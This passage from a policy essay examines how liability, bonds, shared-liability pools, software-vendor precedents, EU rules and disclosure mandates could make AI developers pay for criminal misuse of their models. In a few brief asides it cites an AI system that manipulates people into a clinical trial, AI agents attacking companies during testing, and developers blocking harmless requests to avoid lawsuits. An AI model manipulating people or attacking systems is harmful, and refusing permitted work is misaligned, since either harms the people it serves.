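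The judgment-proof problem arises from rare, very expensive attacks. If the same expected harm came from thousands of small scams, the developer could pay for each one, and λ could be as high as 1.

Being unable to pay for all the harm also gives poorer developers an advantage. Under strict liability, a developer with more than $100 billion would choose early access and make 210, while one with $20 billion would make 260 from the riskier release, and a new company with only $1 billion would make 298. The new company could use that advantage to undercut careful competitors. A rich developer might be tempted to put a dangerous model in a small subsidiary, because a parent company usually doesn't owe its subsidiary's debts.

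### How much developers could pay

Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, asked in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* which developers could survive a judgment of about $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks any company can insure. He had little doubt that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. But he thought that start-ups such as Mistral, with annual revenue of about $30 million, and Cohere, with about $100 million, would probably go bankrupt. Most of their assets, such as algorithms and a brand, are hard to sell, and much of their value lies in their employees, who can leave.

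A developer with a rich owner may still be unable to pay damages. Trout put Elon Musk's fortune at about $374 billion in 2025, when his company xAI had annual revenue of about $100 million. Victims who won a case against xAI could normally have collected from the company but not from Musk.

Trout also thought that a $20 billion judgment might bankrupt Anthropic, although it had a better chance than the other start-ups of raising the money. That assessment quickly went out of date. By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), or $131 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly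 strong* (Williams, 2026).

On either figure, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion disaster in the example. If courts made it pay, λ would be 1, and a developer with the example's costs would choose early access.

But victims might have to share that cash with other creditors. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70%, or $441 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing the following week put the company's total purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion. Suppose the disaster drove away Anthropic's customers and the company went bankrupt with its $122 billion unspent. If suppliers claimed the full $441 billion and the court treated every claim equally, victims would receive about $23 billion of their $100 billion. Suppliers would probably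 claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else, but any lender with collateral would be paid before the victims.

Revenue is an even worse guide to what victims could collect. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo reports an operating loss of $567 million, so the quarter's sales left nothing for victims. A reported loss can be just as misleading. Anthropic lost about $80 billion on paper in the first half of the year, mostly because its rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over those six months.

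Anthropic's market value is much larger than its cash but much less dependable. On November 19, its first day of trading, its shares rose as high as $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By mid-afternoon they had fallen to about $95, erasing more than $300 billion of market value on a day when nothing had gone wrong. The sale raised $81.3 billion, but some of that may have gone to existing owners. The company receives nothing for shares they sell, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

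A developer worth $2 trillion could try to pay victims by selling new shares. Investors would buy them if they still expected large profits. But an attack that did $100 billion of damage might lead customers to leave and governments to restrict the model, so the share price could collapse just when the company needed the money.

Trout doubted that OpenAI had $20 billion in cash to pay victims. Investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, but its revenue in 2024 was only $3.7 billion, it reportedly lost about $5 billion that year, and its own projections implied that it could lose $14 billion in 2026. Investors might have lent or invested the $20 billion, or they might have rushed to sell their shares. These figures are more than a year old, and Anthropic's example shows how much can change in that time.

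A developer's market value may do more to deter it than to compensate victims. If a judgment bankrupts a valuable company, its shareholders can lose the whole business, including future profits that victims may never collect. Suppose the developer in the example would lose its $20 billion and a business worth another $40 billion to its shareholders. It would then have $60 billion at stake, so λ would effectively be 0.6 and the developer would choose early access. Victims might still receive only $20 billion.

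Even a developer worth $2 trillion could not pay for the worst possible harms. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a terrorist used a model to create a similar pandemic, the developer could lose at most an eighth of the cost. A λ of 1/8 leads to basic release in the running example. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and Anthropic's filing warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

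A developer may also have plenty of money in a place that victims can't reach. Weil points out that it can be hard to collect from a foreign company with few assets in the country where the harm happened. If a Korean bank won a case against DeepSeek, it could face this problem. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's court judgments.

### Bonds and minimum assets

Governments could require companies to show that they can pay for the consequences before doing dangerous things. Texas did this with oil and gas. A producer that goes bankrupt can leave behind unplugged wells that pollute groundwater, and the state may have to clean them up. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require all producers to post bonds, which are financial guarantees that the state can collect if a producer doesn't plug its wells. A producer could cover ten wells or fewer with a $25,000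 bond, while one with 100 or more needed $250,000.

The economist Judson Boomhower used the state's records in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) and found that small producers afterward pumped less oil and gas and did considerably less environmental damage. Most of the production they gave up went to larger companies with better environmental records, although some high-cost production stopped. This suggests that some small producers had stayed in business partly because they could leave other people to pay for their worst accidents.

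The same thing could happen in AI if developers with little money are releasing models that they couldn't afford to release if they had to pay for the harm. Criminals can also keep using an open-weight model after its developer has gone bankrupt, just as an abandoned well can keep leaking after its producer has.

But a bond for a well is much easier to set. Texas had plugged many wells and knew roughly what it cost, while nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters. The sums are also much larger for AI. To make the developer in the running example choose early access, a regulator would have to require more than $50 billion in assets. Very few companies have that much, so the rule would protect the largest developers from competition. It would also keep small developers from releasing harmless models unless the regulator set a lower requirement for those, which would take a good estimate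 of the most harm each model could do. Weil thinks such estimates would probably require advances in testing.

A regulator would also have to decide what counts as an asset. If it looked only at cash, a developer could meet the requirement with $50 billion it had already promised to suppliers. A bond or a separate fund would keep the money available for victims, but the developer couldn't spend it on anything else. Compulsory insurance would cost the developer less, though no insurer is likely to offer anything close to $50 billion in coverage.

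### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for disasters that would bankrupt them. If a model does limited harm, but the incident shows that it could easily have caused a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, he wants courts to add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose someone uses a model to attack a city's power grid, and an engineer notices in time to limit the blackout to one neighbourhood. The residents could sue the developer over their ruined freezers and spoiled food, and the court would add a large sum for the risk of a citywide blackout.

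In the running example, the developer's bankruptcy would leave $80 billion of the $100 billion unpaid. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, a court could charge $8 billion for each near miss, which a developer with $20 billion can afford. With basic release, the developer would expect to pay 40 for the disaster and 160 for near misses, which adds up to the full 200, so λ is 1. If safeguards and early access prevent near misses at the same rate as disasters, the developer chooses early access.

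This doesn't work for much larger disasters. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, courts would have to charge $98 billion for each of the ten near misses. The developer could pay only $20 billion each time, so λ could be no higher than 0.22, and the developer would go back to basic release. Weil acknowledges the problem and calculates that with 1,000 near misses for each disaster, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten near misses, only ten times. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

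Near misses may be rarer for misuse than for malfunctions. Weil's example is an AI system that manipulates people into joining a clinical trial, though neither its developer nor its user wanted it to. Such a system might misbehave in small ways before it does anything terrible, whereas a terrorist planning to release a virus would try to give no warning. Near misses are more likely with cyberattacks, because criminals attempt them constantly and many partly fail.

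Courts would also have to estimate the cost of harm that didn't happen. In the Korean bank attacks, for example, a court would have to decide how likely it was that the attacker could have shut the banks down, and how much that would have cost. American law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. If the neighbourhood's residents lost $10 million, $8 billion would be 800 times their loss.

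### Making competitors pay

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, would instead require that if one developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others cover the rest. American states already do something similar with insurance companies. When one fails, a guaranty fund financed by other insurers pays its customers' claims.

Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. He hopes developers would watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards, because they would all lose money if one was careless. They might also insure each other, as many large American law firms do. Lawmakers could exempt such agreements from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

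Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one of them causes the $100 billion disaster. It loses its $20 billion, the other four pay the remaining $80 billion, and the victims recover everything. But the developer responsible loses no more than it would have without the scheme. It still makes 260 from basic release, 244 from safeguarded release and 226 from early access, so, left to itself, it chooses basic release.

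The developer's competitors have a strong reason to talk it out of basic release, under which they expect to pay 160 between them. Safeguards would save them 96 and cost the developer only 16, so they could pay it to install safeguards and still save up to 80. Early access would save them another 48 and cost the developer another 18. However, each competitor would save only 12 from early access, so none would pay for it alone, and each might wait for the others to do it. They would also need to know what the developer was planning to release and how dangerous it was, which it might not want to tell them.

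The formula could make up for this by charging a careless developer more, but the measures Friedman suggests, a model's size and the computing power used to train it, wouldn't do that here, because adding safeguards or giving defenders early access doesn't reduce either one. A formula based on how often a model helped with dangerous requests in tests would be more useful, though developers would have a reason to train their models to do well on those tests.

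Friedman considers the moral hazard that a developer might be less careful if competitors will pay for its mistakes. His simplest answer is to make competitors pay only after the developer has lost everything. But he worries that this could destroy a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to someone less careful. He therefore also considers having competitors cover damages above a fixed sum, as a loan that the responsible developer must later repay. In the running example, that sum would have to be at least $20 billion to avoid weakening the developer's incentives further.

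The scheme also depends on courts holding the first developer liable. Friedman says that if courts rarely do, the developer's competitors have little to fear. Under present law, those competitors could probably ignore the scheme for most kinds of misuse.

### The nuclear liability pool

American nuclear plants already share liability for disasters under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every commercial reactor in the country contribute, up to a little over $150 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further damage.

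In the running example, a pool of the same size would cover only $16 billion of the $100 billion loss, which is less than the developer could pay by itself. If the law also capped the developer's liability at that amount, λ would fall from 0.2 to 0.16 even if the developer had to pay the whole sum. If competitors and insurers paid most of it, λ would be close to zero.

Weil argues that a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, because a cap gives companies no reason to prevent harm that exceeds it. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can require operators to do so, whereas Weil thinks no one can yet write such rules for the most advanced AI. A meltdown also destroys the operator's own expensive reactor, whereas a developer still has its model after someone uses it to help attack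 a power grid.

The nuclear industry offers some support for Friedman's hope that competitors would monitor each other. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their safety. Their shared liability may have encouraged this, but they also feared that another accident would bring stricter regulation or turn the public against nuclear power. Many of them had local monopolies on selling electricity, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have more to lose by showing each other how their models work.

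## What software markets show about vendor liability

Criminals have exploited software for decades. Early commentators expected the spread of computers to expose vendors to lawsuits with "catastrophic" consequences, according to *Bad Code* (Chong, 2013). Instead, vendors have paid for very little of the damage, and it isn't obvious that making them pay more would have helped.

### How vendors avoided liability

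Most software comes with a licence that customers accept without reading. The licence typically disclaims any promise that the software is secure and limits what the vendor owes if something goes wrong. Musser (2025) finds in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that courts routinely enforce these terms, even when the customer had no chance to negotiate them.

A licence binds only the people who accept it. Others can sue for negligence, but the economic loss rule limits claims for purely financial loss. Judges fear that without the rule, one mistake could bankrupt almost any company. For example, a flaw in a popular payroll program might delay wages at thousands of firms. Their workers would then spend less in local shops, and the shops could sue too. When the two sides have a contract, judges instead justify the rule on the grounds that customers should negotiate for compensation in advance.

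For software, the rule gives vendors nearly complete immunity, because most programs can't physically injure anyone. Courts have let victims sue when a software flaw made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart, and when a computer chip made a truck stall in an intersection. A company that loses a week's business to hackers has no physical injury to sue over. But Musser notes that the rule varies by state. In a case about data stolen from the retailer Target, a federal judge reviewed the law of 11 states and found that in six of them the rule didn't automatically block the customers' claims.

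Vendors can also blame the hacker, because a court may find that the hacker's crime breaks the causal link between the vendor's carelessness and the harm. Similar reasoning once protected car makers. In the 1960s, American courts were reluctant to hold them responsible for injuries in crashes they hadn't caused. Over the next 30 years, courts came to require makers to design cars that protect people in a collision. Chong points out that Congress also played a part by giving a federal agency the power to set safety rules in 1966. She warns against pushing the comparison too far, because car defects usually put people's bodies at risk, while the risk from a software defect depends on the product, which could be anything from a video game to an aircraft navigation system.

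AI developers have much of the same protection, and Musser expects any new tort rules for software to cover AI. Victims of misuse never accepted the developer's licence, but the economic loss rule still applies to their claims.

### Two breaches of file-transfer software

A customer of Accellion, which sold software for sending large files, paid hackers a $2 million ransom and spent another $375,000 on lawyers and other expenses. Its insurer covered the loss and then sued Accellion in the customer's place, alleging that Accellion had carelessly failed to warn the customer about flaws in the software. Accellion replied that it owed at most the roughly $42,000 the customer had paid in fees. Woods (2024), in *Software Liability and Insurance*, reports that the insurer and Accellion settled without either paying the other.

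Even if the insurer had won, Accellion's liability cap would have kept λ for this loss below 0.02. The insurer had lawyers, money and a customer with a contract, which is more than most victims of misuse have. Woods calls the case rare because insurers seldom sue vendors and many software contracts forbid such suits.

A larger case began in May 2023, when hackers broke into MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. Many of the victims had never dealt with Progress but were customers of banks and other companies that had used MOVEit to handle their data. In July 2025, a federal judge let negligence and breach-of-contract claims against Progress go ahead but dismissed some claims under state consumer-protection laws, according to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025).

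That ruling didn't find Progress liable, and some companies that used its software have paid first. In April 2026, Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or about $12.50 each before legal fees. The month before, a family-owned Nebraska bank agreed to pay $2.4 million. Both settlements appear in Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*.

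### August and Tunca's model

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses a mathematical model to examine whether society would be better off if courts made vendors pay.

In the model, a vendor sets a price and, in the long run, decides how much to spend on securing its software. Users then decide whether to buy. If hackers find a flaw first, they can launch a zero-day attack, an attack made before the vendor has a patch. If someone else finds it first, the vendor releases a patch and each user decides whether to install it.

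Testing and installing a patch costs time and money, so many users don't bother. In simplified form, a user installs the patch if

*q*(*u*) × *L* > *c*

where *c* is her cost of patching, *L* is what an attack would cost her, and *q*(*u*) is the chance that an attack hits her if she doesn't patch. That chance rises with *u*, the number of users who haven't patched. By not patching, she puts other users at greater risk, but she considers only her own loss.

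August and Tunca compare three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor pays some or all of what users lose in a zero-day attack. Under patch liability, the vendor pays a share *s* of users' patching costs. A user then installs the patch if *q*(*u*) × *L* is greater than (1 − *s*)*c*, so more users install it. Under security standards, the government requires the vendor to reach a certain level of security during development.

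Loss liability mostly made society worse off, even though it sounds like the most direct solution. The vendor sometimes invested more in security, but August and Tunca's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, explains that the vendor also tended to raise its price, so fewer people used the software and the vendor had fewer losses to cover.

A small invented example shows how this can do more harm than good. Ten hospitals value a program at $170,000 each, and 50 dentists value it at $40,000 each. An attack would cost every hospital $1 million, while the dentists have nothing worth stealing. The chance of an attack is 10% if everyone uses the program, because the dentists rarely install patches, but only 2% if the hospitals are the only users. The vendor must charge everyone the same price and has no other costs. In millions of dollars:

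| | Sell to everyone | Sell only to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor makes, without liability | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Vendor makes, with loss liability | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Value to society | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Without liability, the vendor charges $40,000 and sells to everyone. With loss liability, it would expect to pay the hospitals $1 million at that price, so it raises the price to $170,000 and the dentists stop buying. This prevents $800,000 of expected losses, but the dentists give up software worth $2 million to them.

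The other two policies did better in different circumstances. These are August and Tunca's long-run results, which allow the vendor to change how much it invests in security:

| Policy | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Can improve security and welfare | Ineffective |
| Patch liability | Making the vendor pay the full cost can be the best form | Making it pay part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
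| Security standards | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than partial patch liability, unless patching is too expensive |

Vendors have too little incentive to secure their software when zero-day attacks are rare, so a security standard can help by forcing them to invest more. When zero-day attacks are common, changing users' behavior becomes more important, and sharing the cost of patches encourages more users to install them.

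A vendor could share the cost by giving a discount to customers who promise to install patches. August, Dao and Kim later modeled a similar idea, in which vendors charge customers for the right to decide when to patch. In their model, the charge greatly reduced the number of unpatched users. But it could still lower welfare when automatic patching was cheap, partly because the vendor's pricing again reduced the number of people using the software.

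### Victims who aren't customers

The victims in August and Tunca's model are all users of the software, so the vendor bears some of their losses even without liability. In the example, hospitals facing a 2% chance of losing $1 million will pay $20,000 less for the program. Strangers don't buy the software, so their expected losses don't lower its price.

Suppose an attack would also cost strangers $20 million. Their expected loss would be $2 million if the vendor sold to everyone, but only $400,000 if it sold just to hospitals. After subtracting those losses, selling to everyone is worth $700,000 to society and selling only to hospitals is worth $1.1 million. Restricting sales now makes society better off, whereas it made society worse off when all the victims were customers. Without liability, the vendor would still sell to everyone, but if it had to compensate the strangers, it would sell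 only to hospitals.

August and Tunca predict that liability leads companies to restrict use, and this therefore probably holds for AI misuse. Their conclusion that such restrictions are usually bad may not hold, because the harm depends on whom the developer excludes and how much those people lose. A higher price may drive away mainly honest users, as in Hay and Spier's example, while identity checks and early access can keep out criminals.

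Patch liability is harder to apply to AI. The developer of a hosted model can improve its safeguards for everyone at once, so users have nothing to install. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install better safeguards may be the criminal, and a discount would not persuade him to install them.

The idea may be more useful for defenders. If a new AI model can find weaknesses in banking software, giving defenders early access helps only if the software's maker and the banks fix them. A small bank might delay the fixes because they are expensive and much of the benefit goes to others (*c* and *q*(*u*) in the economic model). The AI developer could speed up the fixes by paying part of the cost.

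Security standards are easier to apply to misuse because they don't require a victim to find out which model a criminal used. In the running example, a rule requiring early access would lead to the best release even if λ were zero. But the victims would still bear the remaining 20 of harm, and the regulator would need to know which precautions were worthwhile. The regulator in August and Tunca's model can calculate the best standard, but a real regulator might require an expensive safeguard that criminals easily get around.

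Their results also suggest that standards work best when zero-day attacks are rare. If AI makes it easier for hackers to find unknown flaws, there is a stronger case for vendors of ordinary software to share patching costs.

Hardly any government has tried broad vendor liability, so there is little real-world evidence to check the model against. The history of software vendors shows what happens without such liability, but not whether liability would have made software safer, more expensive or both.

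### The American proposal

The United States came closest to making software vendors liable for poor security in 2023. In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's cyber defences, had proposed making vendors liable when hackers exploited a flaw that the vendor knew about and hadn't patched. In March 2023, the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy said that "too many vendors ignore best practices" and called for a law making them liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with a safe harbour for those that developed their software securely.

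The strategy couldn't create this liability without Congress, and no such law appears to have passed. When Musser wrote in November 2025, the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in the idea and had already revoked much of a Biden order on cybersecurity requirements for federal contractors. Federal agencies had penalised some companies for poor security, but those penalties didn't compensate the victims.

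Supporters of liability also disagreed about what the law should require. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* reviews 123 works published between 1967 and 2023 and finds little sign of agreement on whether victims should have to prove negligence or be able to sue over a defective product. Standards for secure development were more popular, and 34 of the 47 works that mention using them endorse doing so.

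Musser identifies another problem with the recent proposals, nearly all of which applied only to flaws that hackers exploit. Musser illustrates it by comparing two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, hackers backed by Russia slipped malicious code into accounting software from Linkos Group, a Ukrainian company that almost certainly couldn't have stopped them. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that shut down computers around the world, and observers largely agreed that it had cut corners. These proposals could have made Linkos liable but not CrowdStrike.

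Rhode Island's AI bill would do roughly the reverse, covering a model's own wrongs but not those a user intends. Musser objects to the software proposals partly because courts rarely make someone prevent a crime when they wouldn't hold that person liable for carelessly causing the same loss directly. It would be odd if a developer had to compensate a bank for a hacker's attack but not for an identical shutdown caused by the developer's own mistake. He also worries that vendors would rush out patches for minor security flaws and break their customers' computers. An AI developer might similarly block harmless requests to avoid being sued over a few dangerous ones.

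He proposes treating software development more like a profession, with liability for malpractice. Vendors would owe a duty only to customers with a contract or something close to one, so they wouldn't face claims from everyone a mistake affected. This might help businesses that buy software, but it would do almost nothing for victims of AI misuse, most of whom have no such relationship with the developer.

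### New rules in Europe

The European Union is about to hold software makers liable for more of the harm their products cause. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that consumers there have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and that the EU updated the rules in 2024. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run online. Victims must show that a product was defective and caused their harm. They don't have to show that its maker was careless, and a licence can't take away their right to claim.

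The directive is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must first write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. A model already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

Under the directive, individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property or the destruction of personal files. They can't claim for purely financial loss. The retired teacher who lost $30,000 to a fraudster's chatbot messages would therefore get nothing, and neither would a hacked bank or customers whose leaked data caused them only ordinary distress.

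The patient who suffered brain damage when a hacker shut down her hospital's computers would have a better chance of compensation under the directive. The developer couldn't reduce its liability merely because the hacker also caused the harm. If the technology made it extremely difficult to prove a defect or its connection to her injury, she might only have to show that the defect or connection was likely. But she would still need to persuade a court that a model is defective if a criminal can get past its safeguards. That depends on how safe the public is entitled to expect the product to be, and courts haven't yet applied that test to misuse under the new rules.

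The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who removed a model's safeguards and posted the modified version for free would probably owe nothing under it to the people poisoned by the water-plant attacker. It is less clear how courts would treat a company that gives away its model's weights to attract customers to its paid services. A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable if the software makes that product defective.

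The EU has also adopted security standards through the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of software and connected devices to design them securely and provide security updates. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers have had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, but most of the other requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. The act is an EU regulation, so it applies without separate national laws. It exempts non-commercial open-source software, and organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

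The act mainly protects people from attacks on the products they use, not from criminals who use those products to attack others. It might require the maker of a coding tool to keep intruders out of customers' computers, but it wouldn't require the tool to refuse to help a customer break into a bank.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more victims of misuse. It would have made it easier to get evidence from developers and to prove that their carelessness had led to the harm. National law would still have determined which losses count, so a fraud victim might have done better in France, where courts are relatively open to claims for purely financial loss, than in Germany.

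The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. The Act lets regulators fine developers, but it doesn't give victims a right to damages.

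Attacks by AI agents during testing have strengthened the political case for a new liability law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible when a system causes harm before its commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Such a law could help a company hacked by a developer's own agents, but it would help victims of misuse only if it also covered crimes committed by users.

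## Making developers disclose flaws, risks and incidents

Victims can't sue a developer, and customers can't leave it, if they never learn that a criminal used its model. A disclosure mandate (a legal duty to report risks, flaws or incidents) could therefore make developers bear more of the harm without a change in liability law.

### Who is supposed to act

When a researcher publishes a flaw in a program, the vendor is supposed to write a patch and users to install it. The timing matters because criminals can read the announcement too and exploit the flaw before users install the patch.

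When a company notifies people that their data was stolen in a breach, they can watch their bank accounts or block new loans in their name. Having to announce breaches also gives companies a reason to prevent them.

AI developers' risk assessments and incident reports go to regulators or the public, and hardly any of these readers can fix a model themselves. The reports reduce harm only if a regulator orders a change, a large customer switches to a competitor, a victim uses them as evidence or another developer avoids the same mistake. So even good evidence that publishing flaws speeds up patches would only weakly support the claim that publishing risk assessments leads to safer releases.

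### How a deadline makes a vendor act

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled when to disclose software flaws in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, someone finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor and to a public body such as CERT. The public body decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Before the flaw is made public, only criminals who discover it themselves can exploit it, but afterwards any criminal can try.

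The vendor pays for the patch, which costs more if it has to be ready sooner, but bears only a fraction λ of users' losses. It therefore takes too long to release a patch if the flaw stays secret. Publishing the flaw immediately makes the vendor work faster, but exposes users until the patch is ready.

An invented example shows why a deadline can be better than either. Suppose a patch that is ready in *t* days costs the vendor $36 million divided by *t*. Users lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $90,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. If λ is 0.25 and the flaw stays secret, the vendor minimises

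36,000,000/*t* + 0.25 × 10,000 × *t*

and releases the patch on day 120. The possible policies compare as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Policy | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret until patched | Day 120 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Published on day 60 | Day 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Published immediately | Day 40 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The vendor meets the 60-day deadline because missing it by a day would save only about $10,000 on the patch and add $22,500 to its share of users' losses. A 30-day deadline would be too short, because the vendor would still take 40 days to release the patch, and the ten days of exposure would bring the total cost to $2.1 million.

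The threat of publication makes a vendor's existing reasons to act more urgent, so it works only if the vendor bears enough of the loss. With a λ of 0.05, the vendor would take 89 days and miss the 60-day deadline. In AI misuse, most victims are strangers to the developer and λ is probably low, so the threat would probably do little.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better patch. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves before the patch is ready, for example by switching off the faulty feature. The public body can then publish the flaw sooner, but this can increase the total harm because other users can't protect themselves.

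AI may make long periods of secrecy more dangerous. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. If criminals with such models raised losses during the secret period to $40,000 a day, the best time for a patch in the example would move from day 60 to day 30. But the vendor would still take 40 days even if the flaw became public sooner, so the best deadline would be day 40.

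### Evidence on patch times

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) tested whether publishing a flaw leads vendors to patch it faster. It covered 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus. Many of the flaws affected several vendors' products, so the study had 1,429 flaw-vendor pairs.

At any given time, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was about two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure would bring patches forward by about 35 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

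Flaws weren't randomly assigned to be published or kept secret, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the result. The study supports the claim that publication puts pressure on vendors. But because it measured patches and not attacks, it doesn't show whether getting a patch 35 days earlier was worth the extra exposure.

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, reanalysed some of the researchers' data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016). He used a set of flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003 rather than the CERT sample. In the raw data, vendors patched secret flaws sooner than public ones. Jones suggested that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first.

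After adjusting for severity and other factors, he concluded that patches took 35% longer on average when only the vendor knew about the flaw. They took about 90% longer for minor flaws but 13% longer for severe ones. He called part of his averaging "hand waving" and gave no margins of error. The model fitted badly, with an R² of 0.148, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A later version had an R² of 0.231 and estimated that patches took 63% longer on average.

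Jones may also have got the direction wrong. He used a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive coefficient for private reporting normally means that patches came sooner, but he read it as a longer wait. On the usual reading, his average result is a 35% higher patching rate for secret flaws, which agrees with the raw data. His coefficients also imply that, for flaws of average severity, vendors patched secret flaws at nearly three times the rate of public ones in 2001, but at a rate about 30% lower in 2003. The result varies too much between years to be good evidence for or against the 2010 study.

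More recent figures come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and normally gives vendors 90 days to fix them. In 2022, the team reported that vendors had taken an average of 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This fits the idea that vendors take fixed deadlines seriously. But the team had no comparison group without a deadline, and it deals largely with big companies that may have become faster anyway.

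### Notifying the victims of a breach

Telang also wrote *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) with Sasha Romanosky and Alessandro Acquisti. American states passed laws in different years requiring companies to notify people about stolen data, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had adopted a law and states that hadn't. They used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

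Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. Company breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If the share was the same for thefts of unknown origin, the laws reduced total identity theft by only about 2%.

The true effect could be larger. Many victims never complain to the commission, and a notice may prompt more of them to do so. A company that has to notify customers in one state may also notify those in states without a law. Both would hide some of the benefit. The true effect could also be smaller, because states that adopted laws early may have been fighting identity theft in other ways. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect.

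A modest effect is plausible, since a notice arrives after the theft and many people ignore it. Notices can also lead to lawsuits, and they provide information that would otherwise be missing. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that American organisations mostly didn't have to report other kinds of cyberattack, so they kept quiet about them to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

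An equivalent law for AI misuse would require developers to tell victims when they discover that a criminal used their model. This could be more valuable than an ordinary breach notice because it would identify the model, which is the fact victims most often lack when they consider suing. Shinhan's customers learned from the bank that their data had leaked, but a security company had to identify the models the attacker had used. The developer of a hosted model could sometimes find evidence of the misuse in its records, while the developer of an open-weight model usually couldn't.

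### What AI developers must report

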